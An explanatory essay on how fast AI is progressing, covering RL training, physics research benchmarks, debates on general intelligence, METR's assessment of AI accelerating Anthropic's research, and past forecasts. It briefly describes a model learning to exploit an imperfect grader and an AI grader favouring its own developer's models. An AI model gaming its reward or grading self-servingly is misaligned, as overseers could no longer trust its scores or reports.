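Companies train models to reason partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored above average. In a simple version, each attempt changes the model in proportion to:

score of the attempt − average score of all attempts

Suppose one attempt in 100 succeeds and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.01, so the success counts for +0.99 and each failure for −0.01. The model learns strongly from a solution it found only once, without being shown how. If all 100 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing.

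The method depends on a scorer that is cheap to run and almost never wrong. Suppose an essay grader accepts every good essay but also 5 per cent of the bad ones. If the model writes one good essay in 100, the grader will accept that one and about five bad ones. About five-sixths of the essays that training rewards are then bad, and the model learns to reproduce whatever got them accepted. Lean almost never accepts a false proof, which matters most on the hardest problems, where correct proofs are rarest.

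When no program can score the work, a company can pay experts to grade it, which is slow, or have another model grade it against written criteria. AI graders have their own biases. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, graded research by other Claude models more leniently than the study's usual grader did.

Training on checkable problems could still improve other work, for instance by teaching a model to look for errors in its own reasoning. Five of the models that FrontierPhysics tested also took TheoPhysEval, so comparing their results is one way to examine this.

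### The same models with less to start from

FrontierPhysics consists of 56 projects that 42 physicists built from their own research. An agent gets a broad instruction, like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project, and has up to ten hours to find the relevant literature, choose a method, do the research and write a paper. A program checks the numbers, and an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judges the research against criteria that the physicists wrote. An attempt passes only if all the numbers are right and it meets every criterion that the physicist considered essential.

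| Model | Calculations solved (TheoPhysEval) | Project attempts with correct numbers (FrontierPhysics) | Project attempts passed (FrontierPhysics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 39% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 46% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68% | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 11% | 4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 42% | 7% | 4% |

Most of Astra's fall, from 98 to 39 per cent, happens while a program is still checking the answers. Only the last part, from 39 to 23 per cent, comes from the quality of the research. An automatic check is therefore not enough to make a task easy for AI. Having somebody decide beforehand what to calculate also seems to help a great deal.

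The projects are also longer. The physicists reported spending more than 8,000 hours on the original research, or about 140 hours per project. On METR's curve for software tasks, a model with a 27-hour horizon and the slope for Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed on about 67 per cent of eight-hour tasks and 27 per cent of 140-hour tasks. Astra's performance fell much more steeply, so length probably explains only part of the drop. The comparison is rough, because the two tests cover different problems and METR's curve comes from a different field.

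It is also unclear how well people would do under the same limits. The physicists' own papers scored 96 per cent on the criteria for written work, but the original projects took about 270 days on average. The study did not give other physicists the same instructions and ten hours, so the pass rates show that agents usually fail, but not that a person would do better.

Physicists examined Astra's failed attempts and found that 48 per cent involved insufficiently rigorous reasoning and 34 per cent involved poor intuition about what mattered. Mistakes in physics were less common. In one typical failure, an agent tested its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the result, so the test could not expose the error. An outside checker would have caught the error, but most research has no outside checker.

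These weaknesses are shrinking. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7 per cent of its attempts and Claude Opus 5 passed 10 per cent, each about three times the rate of the same company's earlier model. Sceptics can still fairly say that AI is much worse at open-ended research than at set problems.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

If AI's abilities all rise together, success in mathematics is a good reason to expect success elsewhere. The psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander argued about this in the autumn of 2026, after Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined and set out his case in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). They disagreed mainly about whether AI will exterminate humanity, but one of Pinker's objections applies to any forecast of superintelligence.

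Pinker rejects the idea that intelligence is a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence. In the passage Alexander quotes from the letter, Pinker argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will pass people. He says his argument needs no deeper theory. He also cites research finding that animal species that do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In an AI study he cites, by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in models' benchmark scores.

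To find such a factor, statisticians look for the one number per model that best reproduces its scores on every benchmark. If there are n benchmarks and each pair has the same correlation r, the share of the variation that this number explains is:

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

With eight benchmarks and a correlation of 0.77, a single factor explains 80 per cent of the variation. A model that beats its rivals on one benchmark therefore usually beats them on the others too. Alexander slightly overstates the finding when he says that the factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation on *any* benchmark, because the figure is for all the benchmarks together.

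Pinker had answered this kind of argument in 2022. Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, quotes him comparing general intelligence to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a more powerful engine may well have a better sound system too, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and extrapolating it to a "supervehicle" is fantasy. Similarly, children get better at both reading and running between the ages of five and 15, so a single factor, age, would explain much of the variation in both, even though they are different abilities.

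But Pinker's comparison doesn't address Alexander's argument, which doesn't require these skills to be the same ability. If more computing and data improve every skill, the way growing up improves all of a child's skills, then every skill will keep improving for as long as companies can supply more of both.

The 80 per cent figure doesn't show that success on checkable tasks extends to other work either. Every benchmark in the study had answers that someone could score, so the factor may not extend to work that nobody has turned into a benchmark. It also compares models only with one another, and a model can beat its rivals at everything and still be far worse than people at some things. In the physics results, the two strongest models are well ahead on both tests, as Alexander would expect. But Gemini 3.8 Flash solved two-thirds of the calculations and failed all 168 of its project attempts,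 while two models that solved fewer calculations each passed a few.

Alexander accepts that AI's abilities are "spiky", better than people's at many things and worse at others. If improvement continues, he argues, AI will eventually overtake people even where it is weakest. He compares Pinker's argument to a 2017 joke paper, which argued that machines could never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions. A cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person, but it is longer, wider, taller and heavier, whereas a ten-metre snake is longer than a person and much thinner. Today's AI is more like the snake, and superintelligence by definition has to exceed people in every dimension, as the ship does.

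This reply also gives no date. Suppose an ability has to double six times before AI matches people at it. That takes two years if it doubles every four months and nine years if it doubles every 18 months. A forecaster who expects superintelligence in a few years has to believe that even AI's weakest abilities are improving quickly, but the best-known measurements cover its strongest ones. Alexander grants that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason for it to do so just below human level. That is fair, but it gives no reason to think that every ability will pass human level before progress levels off.

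Pinker's point about observation and experiment is harder to answer with a trend line. A more intelligent system might learn more from each experiment and so need fewer of them. The reduction probably differs from field to field, and scores in mathematics are little help in estimating it, because mathematicians can often make progress without experiments.

Pinker (2026) resumed the dispute in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* on 23 November. He opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote in which an AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030. Pinker notes that the year its authors had considered most likely was then about six weeks away, though their median dates were somewhat later.

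### From tests to ordinary work

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI helps with real work by randomly allowing or forbidding its use on each of 246 programming tasks. Sixteen experienced programmers did the tasks, on open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent. The tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is not evidence about current ones. But the programmers misjudged their own speed, which is still a good reason to be careful with reports of how much time AI saves.

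METR ran a second trial with newer tools and published early results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took 4 per cent less, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because 30 to 50 per cent of the programmers were holding back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and the trial couldn't measure the savings on those tasks. Their reluctance suggests that they found AI useful, but after the first trial their opinion is weak evidence of how much time it saved.

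METR also compared automatic scores with what a project's maintainers would accept. In August 2025 it reported testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from real software projects. The model's code passed the automatic tests 38 per cent of the time, but none of it was ready to use without further work, because of problems such as missing documentation and poor code quality. FrontierPhysics suggests this gap has narrowed, since about 60 per cent of attempts in which Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 got the numbers right also met the essential criteria for research. The fields are too different for an exact comparison, but in both the automatic score overstated how much of the work was usable.

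If AI could already do most jobs, the effect might show up in employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists at Stanford, found in August 2026 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they called their paper *No Widespread Displacement*. In October the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something besides AI, such as a weak economy, may be reducing young people's chances.

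If AI caused part of the gap, the physics results suggest why it would affect beginners first. Junior staff often get well-defined tasks that someone else has chosen. Chandra and colleagues say that some of their problems would until recently have been suitable first projects for new researchers, but no longer are. But employment figures are a poor measure of what AI can do now, since employers can take years to reorganise work around a new tool and can also cut jobs because they overestimate it.

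That delay is central to the argument of Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between improvements in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines. In his 2026 lecture, Narayanan took self-improving AI seriously but still expected gradual change.

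Some evidence from 2026 fits their account. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that databases of security flaws that attackers have exploited grew much more slowly over the year than databases of known flaws. Finding a flaw is only one step towards a successful attack, and the other steps did not speed up as much. Mathematics fits less well, since submissions of new papers in some areas doubled in less than a year, though METR found it hard to say how much the extra work was worth. Mathematicians could start using AI without a regulator's approval or a new building.

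Slow adoption is a strong objection to the claim that AI will transform the economy within a few years. It is a weaker objection to imminent superintelligence, because a machine could surpass everyone at mental work before most employers had found a use for it. Slow adoption can still slow AI's progress where AI can improve only through experience in the world. Developers of self-driving cars needed years of driving on public roads to find the rare situations their systems handled badly, and a faster computer could not have replaced all of that driving.

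## Is AI speeding up its own development?

Slow adoption is less of an obstacle inside the companies that build AI. Their researchers work mostly on computers and get the newest models before anyone else. If those models help them build the next ones sooner, progress will speed up, and forecasts that assume a constant rate will give dates that are too late. AI might then take two or three years to match people at a skill that would take it nine years at today's pace.

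Most forecasts of imminent superintelligence depend on AI speeding up its own development, because the trends measured so far cover only some of the abilities a superintelligence would have. This requires less than Good's argument did, because AI only has to be good at AI research, not at everything, to begin improving itself. How far it then improves depends largely on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

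### When feedback accelerates and when it fades

A simple model shows what runaway progress depends on. Suppose AI does all of a company's research on a fixed set of chips, and its capability is the amount of research the software can do on those chips in a month. The company has put 12 units of research effort into its software so far, and its AI now supplies one unit a month, so doubling the total takes 12 months. The next doubling needs 24 more units, and how long it takes depends on how much more capable the earlier work has made the AI.

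| Capability gained each time total effort doubles | Months for four successive doublings of effort | Overall gain in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two doublings (×4) | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 256-fold in 22.5 months |
| One doubling (×2) | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 16-fold in 48 months |
| Half a doubling (×1.41) | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 4-fold in 87 months |

If r is the number of times capability doubles when total effort doubles, each doubling of effort takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. Doublings therefore get faster and growth accelerates when r is above 1, while growth slows but never stops when r is below 1. In the top row, the total time approaches 24 months as the number of doublings increases, so the model reaches infinite capability after two years. Real chips cannot provide that, so something outside the model would have to end the process, and the model does not predict how capable AI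 would be by then.

Computing power is one such limit, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple formula in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

research effort = √(labour × computing power)

Under this formula, four times the labour on the same chips produces only twice the effort. In the top row, the AI is four times as capable after the first year, but it would supply two units a month instead of four. The next 24 units would take another 12 months, and so would every later doubling. With a fixed number of chips, the threshold for runaway growth therefore rises from r = 1 to r = 2. Buying more chips would speed up progress again, but building a data centre takes longer than copying a program.

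Experiments also take time, and some can't start until others finish. If experiments took up half of a project's time and AI did everything else instantly, the project would go only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude produced code faster than people could review it. Data could also be a limit if models run out of new material to learn from and AI can't make more of good enough quality.

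### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The model does not give a value for r, so the dispute depends on what is happening inside the companies. The most thorough outside assessment so far is METR's, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people, whom Anthropic did not pay.

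METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which the company's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR had thought that a large acceleration would be surprising, but most of the staff on the project came to accept the estimate, although they still disagreed among themselves.

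The scores alone are weaker evidence than the interval suggests. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate, could explain the public models' scores. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the philosopher Toby Ord made a similar objection even with the unreleased models included. Ord argued that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain, and that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for it. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic had left in.

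According to Bot Mutiny, METR's own estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and its estimate was 1.4 when it included models from every developer. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's early scores may have been unusually low, so some of its later growth was catching up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If Anthropic was catching up, its acceleration is weaker evidence of how fast the whole field is moving. The published figures make some acceleration likely, but they do not establish a doubling by themselves.

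### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration today, but calls this very uncertain. If that guess is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, and AI raises the pace by roughly 60 per cent.

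Naam reports a different explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. This does not flatly contradict METR, because a company can also spend money on staff, data and experiments. But the more of the acceleration these inputs explain, the less of it can be due to AI.

The timing does not settle whether AI is speeding up its own development either. Anthropic's scores began to climb faster around October 2025, soon after Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Yet the company estimates that Claude was still leading less than 1 per cent of its research work in February 2026. AI can help people with research long before it leads any, and METR's interviews suggest that this help is still the main source of the gain. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played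 a large part in the faster progress of late 2025. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It is not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Outsiders cannot check the finding, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Yet this finding matters most for the feedback model, in which bottlenecks determine whether one acceleration leads to another.

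Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The top row of the table shows how an extrapolation could give that date. If Anthropic made two years of progress in the 12 months to October 2026, and each further two years of progress took half as long as the previous two, the next periods would last six months, three months, six weeks and so on, all within the year ending in October 2027.

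But researchers have seen the growth rate change only once. A single increase followed by steady growth at the new rate would fit the published scores about as well as compounding would. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen again recently, which would favour compounding, but a year of scores from one company is very little data for choosing between the two.

### Twelve times as productive?

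Anthropic's staff report a much larger benefit from AI. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that staff put little effort into their answers and that one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

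METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May, objecting to its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR also noted that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get, as its 2025 trial with programmers had shown.

Still, a large gain in researchers' productivity can produce a much smaller gain in progress, as Cotra explains. Progress comes from more training compute and better software. If better software had been providing half to two-thirds of the growth, it would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace by itself. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses a range of two to three. Under her formula, researchers' labour must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster work also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the estimate to about ten.

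Cotra finds it striking how close this is to the twelvefold figure in the polls. The match is less impressive if METR's estimate is slightly off. With the lower figure of 1.3 for overall progress, the same steps give only a two- to threefold gain in labour, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. The formula also assumes that labour and computing power matter equally, and squaring magnifies any error in the earlier steps.

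*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site ixbt.com, reports that OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, instead of asking them for a multiple. The median answer was about 40 per cent of their team or 30 per cent of its computing power. Someone who considers 60 people with agents equal to 100 without them values the agents as a 1.7-fold gain (100 / 60 ≈ 1.7). The two companies have different tools, and people may be reluctant to give up their colleagues, but the gap between 1.7 and 12 suggests that the wording of the question matters a great deal.

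Counts of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculated that the eightfold increase would still imply more than double the output per researcher if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. Colleagues of his disagree with his conclusion. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain, taken literally, would make AI as useful as having every employee think, code and hold meetings at four times the normal speed. The article called that very unlikely at the time.

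### What Anthropic took out

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether its findings depended on the missing parts. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and METR's findings did depend on the removed material. METR commented that the public now has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal for questions this important. Publishing the full report might not have ended the argument, because even METR's and Anthropic's researchers, who had all the evidence, were unsure how to put it together.

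McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks. Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that says it will soon double its own pace, and praised OpenAI for publishing more.

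McCandlish's argument for withholding evidence is reasonable for a new training method, which a rival could copy. It is less persuasive for summary figures, such as how much each possible bottleneck would slow progress, though outsiders can't tell how much those figures would reveal about the methods. His reasoning also implies, awkwardly, that the case for hiding evidence that AI is accelerating its own development grows stronger as the evidence does, so the public would be least able to check the claim when it mattered most.

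The assessment did correct the company's own account. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez reports that METR's analysis of the company's private numbers gave 1.97, barely under 2. METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

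Anthropic later told investors that it had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, a judgment based partly on what it expects from its next models. A company selling shares may gain by appearing to move fast. But Anthropic had also planned to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time it reached that threshold, which gave it a reason to say it was further away. Its earlier understatement shows that companies don't always exaggerate their progress.

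### What the companies count

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published figures on AI's role in research, and the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI's figures are success rates. Its agents succeeded at 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23 per cent in March, and at 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent. These rates cover only the work that researchers chose to delegate. If researchers delegated a tenth of their work, agents that succeeded 46 per cent of the time would be doing less than 5 per cent of the research. OpenAI warns that some of the rise may come from changes in what people delegate.

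Anthropic instead estimates the share of its research and development that Claude leads. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company uses Slack messages and other internal records to rate the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is one step below full autonomy and means that AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. AI models did part of the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

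Neither figure measures how fast AI is improving. On OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the leading models since late 2024. Over a few months of 2026, the daily agent work for each OpenAI researcher rose from half an eight-hour day to 5.7 eight-hour days. The comparison is loose, because Epoch's figure covers a period when progress had already quickened, and the benefits of the extra work may not have reached finished models yet. Even so, OpenAI's progress has not visibly doubled despite a more than tenfold rise in agent labour. The model would predict this if limits on chips and experiments are holding researchers back. In September OpenAI wrote that, because of such bottlenecks, the overall pace of progress would probably lag behind its figures for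 coding and experiments.

Success rates also varied widely between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 35 per cent of those to launch one and 25 per cent of those to write code for running finished models. Naam calculates that the agents reach 80 per cent reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts OpenAI's data for unclear instructions and faulty tools. His figure for Google is about nine minutes. On METR's test, the best model reached 80 per cent reliability on tasks of about four hours.

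Unreliable agents can still speed up research when their failures are easy to spot. One Anthropic researcher told METR that they had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". It is easy to tell whether an experiment raised a test score. Other failures are harder to notice. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* says that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

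### Newport's objection

Newport thinks AI's role in its own development is the wrong place to look for superintelligence. In September 2026 he argued that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, and that AI companies avoid admitting this by saying their models will work it out. He called that claim a "warmed-over version" of an idea futurists have promoted since the 1960s, and a "rhetorical crutch" for discussing science fiction without engaging with the technical details.

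The idea's age matters little, because METR has systems to test it on and Good had none in 1965. Newport's complaint about the lack of detail is weaker now than when he made it, because METR's report, published two months later, examines algorithms, computing power, experiments and data separately. But the public can read only METR's conclusions on most of these, so sceptics still lack the technical details. OpenAI's data are more open and support the narrower claim that agents do a growing amount of useful research work under human direction.

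Newport also says that merely scaling up language models will not be nearly enough, and that superintelligence is many key innovations away. If faster scaling did not cause the acceleration, as METR's finding on training compute suggests, then much of Anthropic's extra progress came from better methods or other inputs rather than bigger models. Newport could reply that these are improvements to the same kind of system. But his essay does not name the missing innovations, so nobody can check whether the companies are getting closer to them.

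The best evidence on his side comes from OpenAI's researchers, whom the company asked about the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those working on safety and on the later stages of training credited all of the ideas to people. In pretraining, however, researchers had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had contributed important insights. If superintelligence needs several conceptual breakthroughs, agents that mainly carry out people's ideas will bring it closer only by letting people test more of them. One of the pretraining researchers said he was still better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would remain true for long.

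## Whose predictions have come true?

Since the 1950s, scientists have been predicting when machines would take over intellectual work. The most quoted failed prediction is from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Many writers date the remark to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book.

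### The old record

For Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources to see what forecasters should learn from such failures. He found that the early hype was real but that later writers often exaggerate it. Simon, for example, added that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. This softens his economic forecast more than his technical one, because even if a machine does every job better, people keep a comparative advantage in the jobs where its lead is smallest. Another famous quotation may be invented. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine of average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains at least one clear error, giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald.

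Other failures are well documented. Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that his intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his estimate for the ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected human-level AI within 20 years and 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years. Both groups were wrong, but the 42 per cent who expected it to take more than 50 years were right, even though the survey took place near the peak of the early hype.

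In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and reduced each of those to a single year. Over a third of these dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whenever it was made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates looked no different from other people's. In 2016 Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and both men agreed. Muehlhauser found a further weakness in such collections. About 70 per cent of the individual forecasts in the one he examined came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, or the interviewees of one blogger. Because people in these groups talked to one another, their errors were not independent.

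Laplace's rule, an old formula in probability, gives a rough idea of how much 70 years of failure should count. If something has not happened in n years and nobody knows anything else about it, the rule gives it this chance of happening in the next m years:

m / (n + m + 1)

Seventy years after the Dartmouth project, human-level AI would have a 5/76 chance, or about 7 per cent, of arriving within five years. To raise that to 50 per cent, a forecaster would need evidence that is about 14 times as likely to appear if human-level AI arrives within that time as if it does not.

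The rule leaves out everything people have learned since 1956, so it is only a starting point. How far to move from it depends on whether today's forecasters reason as Simon's generation did. Muehlhauser quotes a history of the field according to which the first researchers believed the principles behind great chess playing were the principles of all intelligence. That belief is close to Alexandr Wang's argument from the Riemann hypothesis, so the old failures count heavily against his argument. They count much less against an extrapolation from METR's time horizons, because nobody had such measurements in 1960.

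### Forecasts for the 2020s

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI and other dangers. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. The same year Paul Christiano publicly put the chance below 8 per cent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. A Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

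One surprise proves little, since events with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in 43 times. But the superforecasters also underestimated progress on the tournament's other AI benchmarks. Across four of them, they gave what happened an average chance of 9.7 per cent, while the experts gave it 24.6. The superforecasters' reputation also comes from a different kind of question. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study that found they could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could judge events 60 days away. The Olympiad question required them to forecast three years ahead, about a technology with few precedents.

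People who already expected fast progress did better. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, most of whom found the survey through X and an AI newsletter. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent by the end of the year, and the result was 40.7. They were slightly too optimistic about a coding benchmark (they forecast 88 per cent and the result was 81) and much too cautious about a cybersecurity one (they forecast 62 and the result was 82). They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year, and the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

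In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had come closer but still underestimated it. Only company leaders had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd reports that his own forecast was also too low. As part of a forecasting panel in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. AI passed that figure before the end of 2025 and had reached 94 per cent by September 2026.

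AI has advanced faster in mathematics than almost anyone predicted. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have done so in September 2026, with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, though nobody had formally validated it by October. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another prize problem, followed in November.

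Todd has argued since March 2025 that AGI could well arrive by 2030, so his conclusion favors a view he already held. Most of the predictions he scored were about benchmarks and revenue. He notes that he and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. Her first forecast was more accurate than her revision, unless METR's November figure of 27 hours badly understates what models can do.

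Cotra had missed in the other direction before. Her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy compared the computing power AGI might need with what companies were likely to have, and its forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing the huge growth in data centres. Her main mistake was assuming that better algorithms would make computing power go 30 per cent further each year, when the real figure was about 200 per cent. Over ten years, the first rate gives a 14-fold gain and the second a 59,000-fold gain, so a single wrong input can move a predicted date by decades.

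### Promises and denials with dates on them

Most of these forecasts came from people little known outside the field. The public arguments depend more on a few famous people, some of whom have committed to dates.

| Who and when | Words | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Pinker, 1994 | "The gardeners, receptionists, and cooks are secure in their jobs for decades to come" | At least 2014 | Right, though software now does part of a receptionist's work |
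| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 | Missed |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | A model trained on text is "never going to learn" that pushing a table moves the things on it | None | Wrong by 2023 |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than the smartest human" is "probably next year, within two years" | April 2026 | Missed |
| Gary Marcus, January 2025 | "We will not see artificial general intelligence this year" | End of 2025 | Right on any demanding definition |
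| Sam Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Disputed |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | "three to six months, where AI is writing 90% of the code" | September 2025 | Missed |

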